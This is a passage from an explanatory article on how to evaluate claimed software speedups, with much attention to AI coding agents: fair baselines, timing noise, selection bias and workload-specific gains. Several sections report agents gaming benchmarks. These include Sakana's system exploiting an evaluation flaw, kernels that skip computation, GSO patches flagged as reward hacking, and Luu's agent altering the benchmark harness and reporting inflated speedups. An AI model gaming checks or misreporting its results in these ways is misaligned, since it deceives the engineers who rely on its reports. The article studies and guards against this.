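| One-dimensional flow | 1,000x | 10x slower |
| Movement of a substance in one dimension | 24x | 10x slower |
| Poisson's equation | 12x | 35x to 500x slower |

The neural operator's 1,000x speedup came from comparing runs of unequal accuracy. Its developers had timed a standard solver on a detailed grid of 256 by 256 cells, which took 2.2 seconds, while the less accurate neural network took 0.005 seconds. A standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy by using a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that by comparing runs of different accuracy, one could "prove" that a method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. When they used a different standard method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, storing several numbers for each cell, the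 network was only 7x faster. The hardware still differed, with the network running on a GPU and the solver on a laptop's CPU.

The 80x result compared the methods at equal accuracy, but the baseline was slow. On a GPU, another standard method was more than 80 times as fast as that baseline, which cancelled the gain. The developers of the machine-learning method later made the same comparison and also found the stronger standard method faster than their own.

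McGreivy and Hakim wrote to the researchers whose papers they had assessed. Of the 15 who replied, seven agreed with them and six disagreed, and they changed seven entries as a result. They chose the ten results they repeated mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems, so the 70% failure rate may not hold for the rest. The finding that 79% of the papers used a weak baseline comes from the whole review, but it depends partly on their judgement of which methods were efficient.

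They also recommend counting the cost of preparing the faster method. If the data and training together take C seconds, one run of the standard method takes t seconds, and the new method is s times as fast, the new method starts to save time after

N = C / (t × (1 − 1/s))

runs. With ten hours of preparation, a standard run of one second and a speedup of 7x, that is 42,000 runs.

### The baselines behind agents' gains

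AlgoTune is a benchmark of 154 numerical tasks, such as compression and encryption, in which models try to write code that runs faster than existing libraries. According to Epoch AI, it times each answer against reference code from popular libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. Santilli, who describes the benchmark on a personal website, attributes the speedups mainly to faster external libraries and to compiling Python code with Cython.

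An engineer who uses the slower library would benefit from switching to the faster one. But if the faster library already existed, the speedup is mostly evidence that the agent knows which library to use. Testing whether the agent has improved on existing software would require timing its code against the fastest existing library for each task.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline. It provides versions of its 689 kernels in C and Fortran, which are already fast, and compares agents with tools that automatically spread such code over many threads. The agents' speedups reached 4.2x. This is far below the many reported speedups in the hundreds, but much less of it comes from leaving Python or using idle cores.

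In the case studies that Li and colleagues collected, the largest gains came from projects that changed the most at once:

| Project | What the agents changed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| RustQC | Merged 15 tools into one program, in the language Rust | 63x |
| HelixForge | Moved the work to a GPU and dropped one stage | 59.6x |
| Trim Galore | Rewrote the program in Rust | 7x |
| FastQC-Rust | Rewrote the program in Rust | 3x |
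| HI.SIM | Edited the existing program | 1.45x |
| hifiasm | Edited the existing program | 1.34x on synthetic data, 1.17x on human data |

These are different programs, so the table can't show how much speed a new language or a GPU adds. Hifiasm's existing code may have been much better than the code in the tools RustQC replaced.

RustQC checks the quality of genetic data. The 15 older tools it replaces each read the same large file, and one of them ran another program four times per sample. RustQC reads the file once, which cut disk traffic from 2.5 terabytes to 0.1. Merging the tools into one program in their original languages could also have avoided much of that traffic, so Rust probably accounts for only part of the gain.

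The 63x speedup is also based on running the old tools one after another, which takes 15 hours and 34 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for RustQC. The slowest tool accounts for 9 hours and 45 minutes of that. A lab with enough machines to run all 15 tools at the same time would wait only for the slowest one, so its speedup would be about 39x.

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real genetic data so researchers can test programs that look for mutations. The older tool, BamSurgeon, starts several other programs for each mutation and then matches every edited piece of DNA to the genome again. HelixForge edits the data on an NVIDIA H200 GPU and skips the second matching. Its developers don't report how long the new method takes on a CPU, so readers can't tell how much of the 59.6x speedup comes from the GPU.

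Part of the overall speedup came from outside the editing step. In the times the developers report, editing fell from 1,557 seconds to 16, and the rest of the run, which they describe as shared by both tools, fell from 53 seconds to 11. If the rest had still taken 53 seconds, the overall speedup would have been about 23x. The speedup of the editing step alone, nearly 99x, is easier to interpret, though it still combines the effects of the new hardware and the new method.

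Woolf reports speedups of 2x to 20x for Rust programs written by agents, and names the competing libraries. For UMAP, these include cuML and umap-rs, an existing Rust library. Willison (2026) describes an earlier project in which Woolf set out to reimplement much of scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library for Python. Naming the competing libraries makes a speedup much easier to check, because anyone can install and time them.

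The "True Performance Baseline" in Woolf's prompts measures progress over the code that the agent wrote first, which may be slow. Suppose the first draft takes 12 seconds, the best rival takes 4 and the final version takes 2. The final version is six times as fast as the first draft, but only twice as fast as the rival. An engineer should use the first comparison to decide whether the agent is still making progress, and the second to judge the finished library.

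### Tuning the baseline equally hard

The most demanding test of a speedup is to put as much effort into speeding up the old program as went into the new one. For example, Phil Ewels, one of the contributors to the case studies, used an agent to rewrite FastQC, a Java program that checks raw genetic data, in Rust. The new version was three times as fast. The original author did not want it to replace the Java version, so Ewels used agents to improve the Java program as well, and it also became three times as fast.

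The Rust version runs at about the same speed as the improved Java program, so its gain came from improvements that either language could use. Before the Java program was improved, that gain could easily have been credited to Rust. Language can still matter a great deal. In the matrix multiplication example, C is 18 times as fast as plain Python.

An engineer can run the same test in two stages. In the first, the same model tries to speed up the old program with the same budget, profiling tools and number of attempts, but without seeing the new version. In the second, it sees the new version and carries over whatever it can. Suppose the old program takes 100 seconds and the new one takes 10, and the old program drops to 40 seconds after the first stage and 20 after the second. The 10x speedup is then the product of 2.5x from ordinary tuning, 2x from ideas in the new version that also work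 in the old program, and 2x that requires the new program.

Giving the baseline equal effort once meant that people had to spend weeks improving a program they hoped to beat, so few did it. Now it often takes little time or money. The search that produced the 3.7-millisecond load balancer took about five hours and cost less than $10, and a second search would cost about the same.

If several models worked on the new program, the same models should work on the old one. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how many models worked on each program. According to the blog post *the skeptic who got benchmaxxed*, Woolf found that one model typically made code 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and that a second model then made it faster still.

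If the old program is large or hard to change, an agent may speed it up only a little in this test, even though the program could be much faster. The remaining speedup is then a fair estimate of what the rewrite gains in practice, but it may overstate the advantage of the new method.

### Useful speedups and breakthroughs

One could object that users don't care whether the baseline is fair. If a program took an hour yesterday and takes a minute today, they save 59 minutes either way. Anderson and colleagues defended GPU speedups of 10x to 100x on these grounds. People who develop software for medicine or engineering usually start from an old program that uses one core, and they want to know how much faster their work can get. They have little reason to spend months tuning a CPU version they don't intend to use.

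Such a speedup can still be useful. A hospital that gets its images in a minute instead of an hour benefits from the full 60x, even if a competent programmer could have achieved most of it years ago. But usefulness doesn't make the speedup a breakthrough, which would have to beat the best version that already existed. Nor does it show that well-tuned programs can still be made much faster, because this program was never well tuned.

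Even someone who cares only about usefulness needs to know about cheaper alternatives. Anderson and colleagues describe a speech-recognition program that ran 10.5 times as fast on a GPU as on one CPU core. A version tuned for the same CPU ran 3.4 times as fast on all four cores as the original did on one. The GPU was therefore 3.1 times as fast as the CPU the user already had, which is the speedup to weigh against the GPU's price.

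The same applies to new code. In the invented example of a 12x speedup, users could get 6x by changing the compiler settings and the number of threads, with no new code to review or maintain. A reviewer should ask whether the remaining 2x justifies accepting the agent's change.

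## Ruling out noise, selection and broken tests

Even with a fair baseline, a small speedup may be timing noise. In code that people have already tuned, many gains are between 1% and 3%, and two timings of the same unchanged program can easily differ by that much. A speedup of 50x is too large to be noise, but it may come from a fault in the test.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) covers four benchmarks that pair an ordinary solution to each task with a supposedly fast one. Over 30 timed runs, the supposedly fast solution was measurably faster on only 6.11% of tasks, though some of the other supposedly fast solutions might have been faster on larger inputs. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, a 2025 test of language models' patches on 65 Java tasks found no measurable gain in about a third of the plausible patches.

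### Temperature, clock speed and other programs

A processor lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot, so a program can run more slowly in a warm room or after an hour of benchmarking. Other programs take processor time and, even on a different core, compete for shared cache and access to memory. The newsletter Musings on computer systems adds two sources of noise from the operating system, its regular timer interrupts and its randomisation of memory addresses.

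Averaging over many runs reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a steady drift. Suppose a machine slows by 2% as it warms up over 32 runs. An engineer who times the old version 16 times and then the new version 16 times will find the new one about 1% slower, even if the two are identical. Alternating between the versions cuts this error to about 0.06%.

### Memory layout

A program's speed also depends on where its code and data are in memory. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) measured the speedup from switching the gcc compiler from its second optimisation level to its third, while varying two things that should not matter. Across 33 link orders, the orders in which the build joins compiled files into one program, the apparent speedup of the test program perlbench ranged from 0.92x to 1.10x. Changing the total size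 of the environment variables, the settings that Unix passes to a program when it starts, made the apparent speedup of another program, lbm, range from 0.88x to 1.09x.

Unix puts the environment variables in memory just before the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data. A longer variable shifts the stack, and the processor may then handle the same reads and writes less efficiently. When the researchers fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the variables elsewhere in memory.

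Most programs were less sensitive. The median gap between the best and worst results was 2% for link order and 1% for environment size on a Core 2 processor, and 8% and 4% on an older Pentium 4. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because each layout gives much the same result every time. Even with quiet machines and narrow confidence intervals, Mytkowicz and colleagues could have reached opposite conclusions from two link orders.

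An agent's edit also moves code around in memory, so a 1% gain may come from the new positions. That gain is real for that build on that machine, but the next unrelated edit could remove it. Suppose layout causes a program's running time to vary with a standard deviation of 2%, and other noise has a standard deviation of 1%. If each version were built once and run 16 times, the margin of error on the difference would appear to be ±0.7%, but it would be about ±5.6% once layout is included. Building each version with 16 random link orders and running each build once would reduce it to about ±1.5%.

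Mytkowicz and colleagues did something similar for perlbench, with 484 combinations of link order and environment size. They estimated the speedup at 1.007x, plus or minus 0.003.

*STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) automated the process. The tool moves a program's functions and stack to new random positions every half-second while it runs, and gives new data random addresses. A 15-second run therefore averages over about 30 layouts. The tool slows programs by a median of 6.7%, but both versions run under it.

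Curtsinger and Berger used it to compare the second and third optimisation levels of another compiler, LLVM, on 18 programs. The third level detectably changed the speed of nine programs, making three of them slower. Over the whole set, they could not distinguish its effect from chance (p = 0.264). The third level may still help on average, but any benefit was too small for their experiment to detect.

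### The best of many attempts

An agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest also selects lucky timings. Suppose it tries 60 changes that do nothing and times each one once against an accurately known baseline. The noise is 1%, meaning that about two-thirds of timings fall within 1% of the average. The 60 results average zero, but the best of them will typically show a gain of about 2.3%, because the largest of 60 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The more changes the agent tries, the larger this false gain becomes:

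| Useless changes tried | Expected best apparent gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 16 | 1.8% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 650 | 3.1% |

If the agent resets the reference to the latest recorded time whenever it keeps a change, it will keep about four of the 60 useless changes. Its log will contain a convincing series of small apparent improvements that add up to about 2.3%.

That lucky record then makes real gains harder to find. A change that truly saves 1% now beats the record only if its timing is lucky by another 1.3%, which happens about one time in ten. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls this possible effect lock-in. Timing the reference again alongside every new change avoids it.

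The same selection problem appears in Hu and Tang's study of language models that rewrote their own instructions. When the process reused 16 questions to choose between instructions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on questions kept out of the selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Picking the fastest result also exaggerates the gain when some of the changes work. Suppose the true effects of 60 changes average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and each change is timed once with 1% noise. The best timing will show a gain of about 2.6%, but the expected true gain of that change is only about 0.5%.

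An engineer can remove this bias by timing the winner again and ignoring the runs that selected it. Luck in the first runs doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the measured gain from a useless change will average zero. METR's re-timing showed in this way that the apparent NanoGPT gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were not real. The new runs must come after the final choice, though. If an engineer re-times five useless finalists once each and reports the fastest, the expected false gain is still about 1.2%.

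### How many runs a small gain needs

Fresh runs remove the bias but not the noise, so one new timing is rarely enough. Let σ be the noise in a single run and δ the gain to detect. If an engineer times each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a result counts as a difference if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This gives

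n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)².

With 1% noise and a 1% gain, n is 15.7, so the engineer needs 16 runs of each version, or 32 in all.

| Gain to detect | Runs per version with 1% noise | Runs per version with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63 | 251 |
| 1% | 16 | 63 |
| 2% | 4 | 16 |

The smallest figure is slightly too low because four runs give a poor estimate of the noise. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed by three-quarters, so finding a quieter machine may take less effort than running the program more often.

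Timing all 60 changes 16 times each would take 960 runs, and about 1.5 useless changes would still pass as improvements. It takes fewer runs to time each change a few times, choose the fastest, and then use 32 fresh runs to compare it with the old version.

### A timing protocol

For a claimed gain of a few per cent, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Build both versions with the same settings. If possible, make several builds of each with random link orders.
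2. Decide the number of runs before seeing any results.
3. Run each version once to warm up, then alternate between old and new with nothing else running.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
5. Use fresh runs for the final claim, after choosing the change.
6. Repeat the comparison on a second machine, preferably with a different processor.

Fixing the number of runs in advance matters because noise will sometimes produce a convincing result partway through. An engineer who checks the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

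Suppose 16 runs of each version give averages of 100.0 and 98.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second. The time saved is 1.1 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. The new version is very probably faster, but its true gain could be well below 1%.

In HPCAgent-Bench, Budanaz and colleagues compare medians and use a rank test, which doesn't require the timings to follow a normal distribution. They count a difference only if p is below 0.1, and otherwise record a speedup of 1x. That threshold is fairly lenient, since about one useless change in ten would count as faster. An engineer making a single claim should use a stricter one.

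They also ran agents' answers on a second machine. Between 93% and 99% of those without device-specific code remained correct, and the kernels that had gained most on the first machine generally gained most on the second (a rank correlation of at least 0.84). This is encouraging evidence that large speedups carry over to another machine, but much weaker evidence that a 1% gain does, since a gain that small could disappear without changing the ranking much.

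### Speedups that come from the test

Repeating a faulty test can't reveal the fault, because the false speedup will appear every time. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which compares seven agent setups on 12 tasks, warns that large gains may come from measurement errors, shortcuts or fitting the code to the visible tests.

Sometimes the program skips the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that calculated nothing and passed because the test read the right answer from memory that the reference program had just used. Some tasks also made skipping easy, such as those that asked for the average of numbers that always add up to 1, where the answer was the same for any input.

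A program can also save an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed run. Caching is a legitimate optimisation if users often repeat the same request, but then the benchmark should repeat requests about as often as users do. If users rarely repeat requests, each timed run needs new input.

Lower accuracy is harder to spot when the program changes a setting that the test shares. The agents in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) sometimes changed the precision of calculations for the whole process. The test system therefore restores the required settings before it times the reference program. It also rejects code that alters the timing functions. The researchers discourage such shortcuts in the agents' instructions too, but don't rely on that to prevent them.

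Finally, the timing code may be wrong. A GPU works separately from the main processor, which hands over a task and carries on. If the timer stops before the GPU has finished, it records little more than the time it took to hand over the task. Even a correct timer can mislead when the task is tiny. One KernelBench task took 0.013 milliseconds, so the time needed to start the kernel could hide any difference in how long the calculation took. The benchmark's developers made the task larger, and it now takes about 7 milliseconds.

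A result faster than the hardware limit can reveal some of these faults. Stanford Scaling Intelligence put that limit at 0.138 milliseconds for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100.

### The CUDA claims that Sakana AI corrected

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. The company claimed the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code and had sometimes used it to avoid the correctness check. It apologised and promised to revise the paper.

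*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reported results from a revised system. Its average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13x, but excluding tasks with known flaws lowered this to 1.49x. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x, and a few of these are enough to distort an ordinary average. If 99 kernels have a speedup of 1.5x and one has a false speedup of 100x, the average is about 2.5x.

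Longer runs appear to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured how often optimisations improved the score that the agent could see without improving performance on the real tasks. Across the experiments, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. On KernelBench, it was 73.8%. These figures probably include some overfitting and lucky timings as well as deliberate shortcuts.

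### GSO's detector

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes how GSO's developers looked for shortcuts in agents' patches on their benchmark, which is based on experts' past optimisations. Their detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a set of criteria. GPT-5 judges several times whether the agent's patch games the benchmark, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

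The detector flagged 30% of solutions on average. The correctness tests had caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts passed the tests and were flagged as exploits. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* reports that the share was only 1–5% at GSO's normal threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup. Most of the tricks were too crude to match the expert. An engineer working on new code has no expert speedup to filter by, so the 18% is the more relevant warning, although it comes from 2025 models.

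One flagged patch made the benchmark time a different copy of the library from the one the agent was supposed to improve. Another, by GPT-5, stored the exponentials of all 65,536 values that a 16-bit number can take. Shetty and Jain count this as gaming because it sped up only the case that some tests used and bypassed the function's normal behaviour. But Liquid similarly stores the text for the numbers 0 to 999, and few people would call that cheating, so a reviewer has to decide whether users will benefit.

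Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand while developing the detector, but they don't give its error rate. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly. An engineer can therefore use a model to choose which patches to read first, but should still read any patch with a surprisingly large speedup.

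### What correctness checks can establish

Unit tests show only that a program works in the cases they cover. In one GSO task, an agent sped up Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, by deleting code that let users save certain objects. The patch passed because none of the benchmark's tests covered saving those objects.

Comparing the new program's output with the old program's covers more cases, because the old program supplies an answer for any input. The comparison also requires the new program to reproduce the old one's mistakes, which is usually what an engineer wants from an optimisation. Text and whole numbers should match exactly. Decimal calculations need some tolerance, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

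Budanaz and colleagues let the tolerance grow with the square root of the number of terms in a sum, since rounding errors partly cancel out. For a million terms in 32-bit arithmetic, this allows an error of about 0.01% of the largest output. If the tolerance grew in proportion to the number of terms, it would be about 12%, which could let badly wrong answers pass. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, a program that always returns zero will pass if every correct answer is smaller than 0.01.

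Random inputs make it harder for an agent to prepare answers in advance. HPCAgent-Bench generates one secret set of inputs for feedback and another for the final check, and varies the size of the inputs and the distribution of their values. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. It may still fail more often on other kinds of input, and the tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a million.

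Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a similar fault in another GSO task. The program had a fast way to fetch rows with consecutive numbers, but the model's code checked only the first, middle and last numbers before using it. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 would therefore have returned rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Random lists almost never pass this check, so an engineer would need to test nearly consecutive lists to find the fault.

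A machine-checked proof, like those in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, can cover every input. Software checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But someone still has to check what was proved, because a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right. A machine-checked proof also doesn't show that the new version is faster.

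Proof is easiest for short functions with exact results. It is harder for decimal calculations, where the old and new versions may legitimately differ and the proof has to bound the error. For some small functions, testing every input gives nearly the same assurance with less work. A function of one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and the roughly 4.3 billion inputs of a function of one 32-bit number would take about 72 minutes to test at one microsecond each.

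## Finding which workloads a speedup applies to

Even a careful measurement of a speedup covers only the inputs tested, and people usually reduce the results to one average. An average of 3x can mean that everything runs about three times as fast, or that a few unusual inputs run a hundred times as fast while the rest barely change. Anyone deciding whether to install the new version needs to know which of these is true.

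VieCut is a good program to study because its developers published separate results for two kinds of network. It solves the minimum cut problem, which is to disconnect a network by removing links with the smallest possible total weight (Wang, 2024, *Solving the minimum cut problem for undirected graphs*).

### What VieCut's averages contain

Bader and colleagues, who include VieCut's original developers, had already made VieCut up to 2.5 times as fast as the best earlier programs on real-world networks, using one thread. They then gave the code to Claude Opus 5, in a method they call agentic algorithm engineering. Of the 23 changes the agent kept, 11 came from 16 experiments on one thread and 12 from 28 experiments on 32 threads. Running the code on the test networks took most of the time.

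On one thread, the average running time fell from 25.0 seconds to 7.28, a speedup of 3.44x. On 32 threads, it fell from 23.0 seconds to 1.07, or 21.49x. The two kinds of network gained very different amounts:

| Networks | Number | Speedup on 1 thread | Speedup on 32 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world (web and social networks) | 20 | 1.28x | 1.63x |
| Generated hard cases | 33 | 6.26x | 127x |
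| All | 53 | 3.44x | 21.49x |

VieCut's developers had tuned it by hand for networks like the real-world ones.

The bottom row follows from the other two by geometric mean. On one thread, it is

(1.28²⁰ × 6.26³³)^(1/53) = 3.44.

On 32 threads, the old program failed on four of the generated networks, even with a terabyte of memory and two hours for each. Those four have no speedup to average, so only 49 networks count, 20 real and 29 generated:

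(1.63²⁰ × 127²⁹)^(1/49) = 21.5.

The new version solves the other four as well, a benefit that the average leaves out entirely.

A user's own speedup depends on how much running time each kind of network takes up. If a share w of the old running time went on inputs that are now s times as fast, and the rest went on inputs that are now t times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / (w/s + (1 − w)/t).

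This is Amdahl's law with kinds of input instead of parts of a program. The next table applies it to VieCut, assuming each network's speedup equals its group's average.

| Share of old running time spent on real-world networks | 1 thread | 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.28x | 1.63x |
| 95% | 1.33x | 1.71x |
| 50% | 2.1x | 3.2x |
| 5% | 5.2x | 26x |
| 0% | 6.26x | 127x |

A user would get the headline 21.49x speedup only if about 94% of their old running time was spent on networks like the generated ones. Someone who analyses social networks should expect a speedup closer to 1.6x, which is still a good return on $350 in model fees.

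### Why the hard networks gained more

In each round, VieCut merges nodes so strongly connected that separating them could not give a better cut than the best one found so far. It stops when only two nodes remain. On most networks, every round removes a constant fraction of the nodes. If that fraction is a half, a network of 65,536 nodes takes 15 rounds. On many of the generated networks, however, a round may merge only one pair. If every round does so, the same number of nodes takes 65,534 rounds, and any work wasted once per round is wasted more than 4,000 times as often.

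Several of the agent's largest gains came from removing this kind of waste. The table shows how much each main change improved the average over all 53 networks.

| Change | Session | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different queue when the cut is large | 1 thread | 1.544x |
| On small networks, skip a preliminary step that used only one thread | 32 threads | 1.474x |
| Divide the merging work so that threads don't wait for each other | 32 threads | 1.294x |
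| Keep one copy of the shrinking network instead of one per round | 1 thread | 1.277x and 1.216x, in two parts of the code |
| Test whether threads should share a list of visited nodes | 32 threads | 1.175x |
| Shrink the record for each link from 40 bytes to 24 | 32 threads | 1.131x |
| Return the preliminary answer when it is already exact | 1 thread | 1.093x |

The old queue had a slot of about a kilobyte for every value up to the size of the cut. This did no harm on the real-world networks, where the largest minimum cut is 89, but on the generated networks the largest is 162 million. The new version switches to a different queue when the cut exceeds both 10,000 and the number of nodes.

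Only 14 of the 53 test networks in Bader and colleagues' list meet that condition, and all 14 are generated. If the change did nothing for the other 39, the average speedup on those 14 was about 5.2x, since 5.18^(14/53) = 1.544. So a change that appears to make VieCut 54% faster probably makes it about five times faster for some users and no faster for the rest.

Skipping the preliminary step on small networks is a similar case. VieCut normally starts with a quick approximate method to get a good first guess at the cut. On networks with fewer than 10,000 nodes, that step used one thread and left the other 31 idle. Skipping it reduced the running time on one network from 22.6 seconds to 0.58 seconds. Only 15 of the networks are that small, and again all of them are generated, so the average speedup of 1.474x implies a speedup of about 3.9x on those 15. The change also made VieCut about 5%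 slower on densely linked networks, because it now starts with a worse guess.

Whether threads should share a list of visited nodes or keep separate ones depends on the network. Sharing a list keeps threads from repeating each other's work, but each thread then covers only fragments of the network and may find fewer nodes to merge. A shared list was several times faster on the real-world networks, while separate lists were about ten times faster on the random ones. VieCut had always used a shared list, which suited the networks its developers cared about. The new version tries both in the opening rounds and keeps the faster one.

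Bader and colleagues put the changes into three categories. The largest gains came from removing assumptions in the original tuning that did not hold for the generated networks, such as the assumption that cuts are small. Many other changes, such as the smaller link records, were standard performance engineering that required no understanding of minimum cuts. A few altered the program's decisions, such as whether threads share a list. The agent did not invent a new algorithm. The real-world networks can't have gained from the new queue or the small-network rule, so their speedups of 1.28x and 1.63x probably came mostly from standard engineering.

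### Tuning and testing on the same networks

Bader and colleagues acknowledge that the speedups they report come from the same 53 networks the agent used to tune VieCut, and that nobody has yet evaluated the changes on networks left out of the tuning. They wanted to find out how much an agent gains by tuning a program to a given workload.

They argue that the risk of overfitting is limited, because both groups of networks improved and the largest changes removed work that grows with the size of the input. This is convincing for the queue, since the old one would have been slow on any network with a huge cut. The argument is weaker for the thresholds, because the agent chose the limit of 10,000 nodes using these networks, and 5,000 or 20,000 might work better on others.

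The 127x speedup also depends on how large the developers made the generated networks. At the sizes used in earlier studies, VieCut finished in milliseconds, so the developers enlarged the networks in each of the 11 families until runs took seconds to minutes, then kept the three slowest from each family. The old program's memory use limited how large they could make the networks. Because the agent removed work that grows with network size, the speedup probably increases with size too.

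The rule for accepting changes also allows a change that improves the overall average but slows some networks. For example, making one network 39 times as fast, as the small-network change did, could offset making all 20 real-world networks take 20% longer, because 39^(1/20) is slightly more than 1.2. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the real-world networks got faster overall. An engineer can prevent such a trade by also requiring that no group's average gets worse.

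### The 8.9x on the project page

In November 2026, Heidelberg University's algorithms group, which includes three members of the team, announced VieCut 2.0 with a speedup of 8.9x and identical results. The group didn't specify in the announcement which networks it tested or how many threads it used, and 8.9x matches neither of the September averages. On 32 threads, the geometric mean would be 8.9x if about 61% of the test networks were real-world ones. On one thread, no mix of real-world and generated networks would average 8.9x, because even the generated networks averaged only 6.26x.

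The 8.9x figure may instead be a ratio of total running times. The same announcement gives a speedup of 3.9x for KaHIP, another of the group's programs, and KaHIP's release notes show that this is a ratio of total times. The geometric mean over the same 537 runs was 2.8x. The two differ because long runs dominate a total. If one run falls from 100 seconds to 20 and another stays at 1 second, the total falls from 101 seconds to 21, a speedup of 4.8x, while the geometric mean is 2.2x. VieCut 2.0 may also contain changes made after September. Until the developers publish a breakdown, somebody with real-world networks can go by the 1.28x and 1.63x, but not the 8.9x.

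KaHIP divides a network into equal-sized blocks with as few links as possible between them, which engineers use to spread large simulations over many processors. The group improved it with the same agent method, and the release notes are more informative than the announcement:

- The main program's speedup in total time ranged from 2.3x to 5.5x, depending on which of its six settings people use. The quality of the results stayed the same to within 0.1%.
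- A new setting, "ultra", finds cuts that are 2.2% smaller on average, and 7% smaller on social networks. It takes twice as long as the "strong" setting, but still less time than "strong" took before the agent's work, so users can spend the speedup on better answers.
- ParHIP, the version for many processors, became 2.5 times as fast by geometric mean and 3.2 times by total time, over 180 jobs that used up to 32 processes.

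The notes for ParHIP also include one large example, a network of web pages divided on 128 cores. Dividing the network became 4.1 times as fast, and reading it from disk became 13.8 times as fast. Each step had taken about 67 seconds, so the overall speedup is about 6.3x for someone who reads the network and divides it once, but little more than 4.1x for someone who reads it once and divides it many times. The average cut was 0.7% larger than before, but the five runs of the old version differed from each other by up to 15%, so this could easily be chance.

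### A regex engine tuned to its benchmark

In a more extreme experiment, Luu left an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol almost unsupervised for a month while it built and tuned FRE, a regex engine. Such an engine is a program that searches text for matches to a pattern, called a regular expression or regex. The agent tuned FRE against rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of regex benchmarks. After about two weeks, FRE roughly matched the standard engine for the Rust language, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose one. After another two weeks, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast.

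Luu had told the agent not to overfit. To check whether it had, Luu timed FRE on a holdout workload, one that the agent had not used for tuning. Rebar already included the first few benchmarks Luu considered, so Luu used the benchmarks for ripgrep, a text-search tool by the same developer as rebar. On these, FRE was ten times slower than the Rust engine in the cases it finished. In others, its running time grew so steeply that Luu gave up waiting.

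Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a holdout. After more tuning, FRE was 2.4 times slower than the Rust engine on the holdout overall, and four times slower on the cases that Luu thought mattered most. Luu had seen the same warning work before, and found it more effective than telling an agent not to cheat, but hasn't tried it often enough to know whether it works in general. The agent also had more time to work on the engine, so the warning may not account for all of the improvement.

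The original 1.4x figure turned out to be wrong even on rebar. The agent had changed how the benchmark called the engine, which allowed extra optimisations. When Luu ran the tests as rebar specifies, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust engine. The apparent gap between benchmark and holdout, from 1.4x faster to 2.4x slower, was a factor of about 3.4. The faulty test accounted for a factor of about 2.1, and the difference between the two workloads accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

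A tester can therefore learn from a poor holdout result that something is wrong, but not what it is. Luu kept finding new faults. After a few more hours of tuning, the agent reported that FRE was 1.28 times as fast as the Rust engine. But for one pattern that always matches the whole text exactly once, FRE was returning "one" without reading the text. With this and similar faults fixed, FRE was again 1.4 times slower. After another night of work, the agent reported a 1.5x speedup, at which point Luu stopped checking.

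People overfitted benchmarks long before agents did. Luu recalls that Sun, a computer maker, made one program in the SPECfp2000 benchmark 12 times as fast. The benchmark's overall score is a geometric mean across 14 programs, so this alone would raise it by about 19%. Such tricks used to take skilled engineers a long time, but Luu needed only a few minutes of typing to start the agent that overfitted rebar.

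Developers can overfit to a benchmark without intending to cheat. Böhme explains in *Adversarial Benchmarking* (2026) that once developers test every possible improvement on the same benchmark, the results are no longer independent. Each accepted change depends partly on the peculiarities of that benchmark. The score can then keep rising while performance on a hidden benchmark chosen in the same way stays level or falls.

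### Faster searches for one user

FRE did beat the Rust engine in one part of the holdout, where the same search ran repeatedly and preparation time wasn't counted. It used a mode that compiles the pattern to machine code before searching. Compiling can take several seconds, so the mode is useless for short searches.

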